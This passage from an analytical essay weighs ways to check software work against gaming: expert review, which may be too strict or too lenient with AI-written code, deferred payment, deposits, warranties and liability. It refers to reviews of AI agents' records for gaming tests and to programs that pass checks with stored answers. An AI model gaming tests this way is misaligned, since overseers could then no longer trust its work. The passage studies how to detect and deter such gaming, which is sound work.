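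METR assumed the maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review some of the failures, and found valid work for only 1 of 27 problems. OpenAI's review found flawed tests far more often, probably because it covered only problems that its model kept failing. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* adds that such tests can be too strict because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change.

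The maintainers approved only 68% of the work that their own projects had accepted, although they rated most of the rest as nearly ready. If the trade association's expert were equally strict, about 14 of 45 acceptable programs would fail inspection, and fining every producer whose work failed would mostly punish honest ones. The association could instead penalize only a narrower fault, such as a program treating the tested orders differently from others. The three engineers who reviewed agents' records for gaming agreed fairly well on judgments of this kind.

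Experts can also be too lenient. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand must understand it for the change to work. A reviewer can approve an AI-written change that has already passed its tests without understanding it, and may wrongly believe that they do. Language models also produce code that looks right even when it is wrong, and people tend to trust automated systems too much. Spinellis relies on general psychological research rather than an experiment with code reviewers, so we don't know how large the effect is. Still, it would be sensible for the association to slip a few programs with known faults into the expert's sample and use the share the expert catches to determine which row of the inspection table applies.

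### Paying on later results

The bookkeeper could also hold back part of the fee until the program has handled a year of real orders. Stored totals would not help the programmer pass that check, because nobody knows next year's totals yet.

She has to hold back enough money to make gaming unprofitable. Suppose serious errors appear within a year in 80% of gamed programs and in 10% of honest ones, which might fail on an unusual order that nobody could have foreseen. If she holds back *H*, the programmer loses 0.8*H* on average by gaming and 0.1*H* by working honestly. If gaming saves 1,400 euros' worth of work, it stops paying when the difference, 0.7*H*, exceeds 1,400 euros, so *H* has to be more than 2,000 euros. An honest programmer will then lose about 200 euros on average and will probably ask for a higher fee to make up for it.

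Noisier results make the arrangement more expensive. If 30% of honest programs have serious errors in the first year, *H* has to exceed 2,800 euros, and an honest programmer loses an average of 840 euros. The programmer also has to trust the bookkeeper not to invent errors to keep the money, so a third person may have to settle disputes.

Delay doesn't help if the later payment depends on another weak check. The Indonesian program paid for its roads in three parts (40%, 40% and 20%) and released the second and third only after a village meeting had approved the accounts so far. About a quarter of the money still went missing. A road's lifespan would be much harder to fake. Olken cites an estimate that a good road of this kind lasts ten years and a poor one five. But few builders would wait that long for their money, and a flood can ruin a good road.

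The checker can also ask the producer for a deposit, instead of holding money back, and keep it if the results are bad. Gujarat's regulator had required about 3% of the factories in the experiment to provide a bank guarantee of this kind.

A warranty obliges the supplier to repair faults for a set period, and liability obliges it to pay for the harm those faults cause. Liability can cover far more than the fee, which matters if a 2,000-euro program can send out 50,000 euros' worth of wrong invoices. But the supplier must still be in business and able to pay. Someone must also show that the error came from the program rather than from the clerk who typed in the order, and the bookkeeper would probably need an expert for that too.

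A producer may also make sure that a program works for the twelve months of its warranty and take less care over what happens after that. A longer period reduces this problem, as with the fuel monitors in European cars, but delays the final assessment.

AI developers can't easily train on results that arrive so late. Training requires scores for a huge number of attempts, and after a year the developer may have replaced the model. Later results are more useful for deciding which supplier to hire again, or for finding which quick tests predicted them.

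Random inspection and payment on later results are least useful when the harm is permanent. A bookkeeper can correct a program's wrong invoice with a credit note, but a refund won't restore a deleted ledger or undo a leak of her customers' bank details. She should keep a copy of the ledger where the program can't reach it, and have an expert read the parts of the program that delete records or send data before she first runs it.
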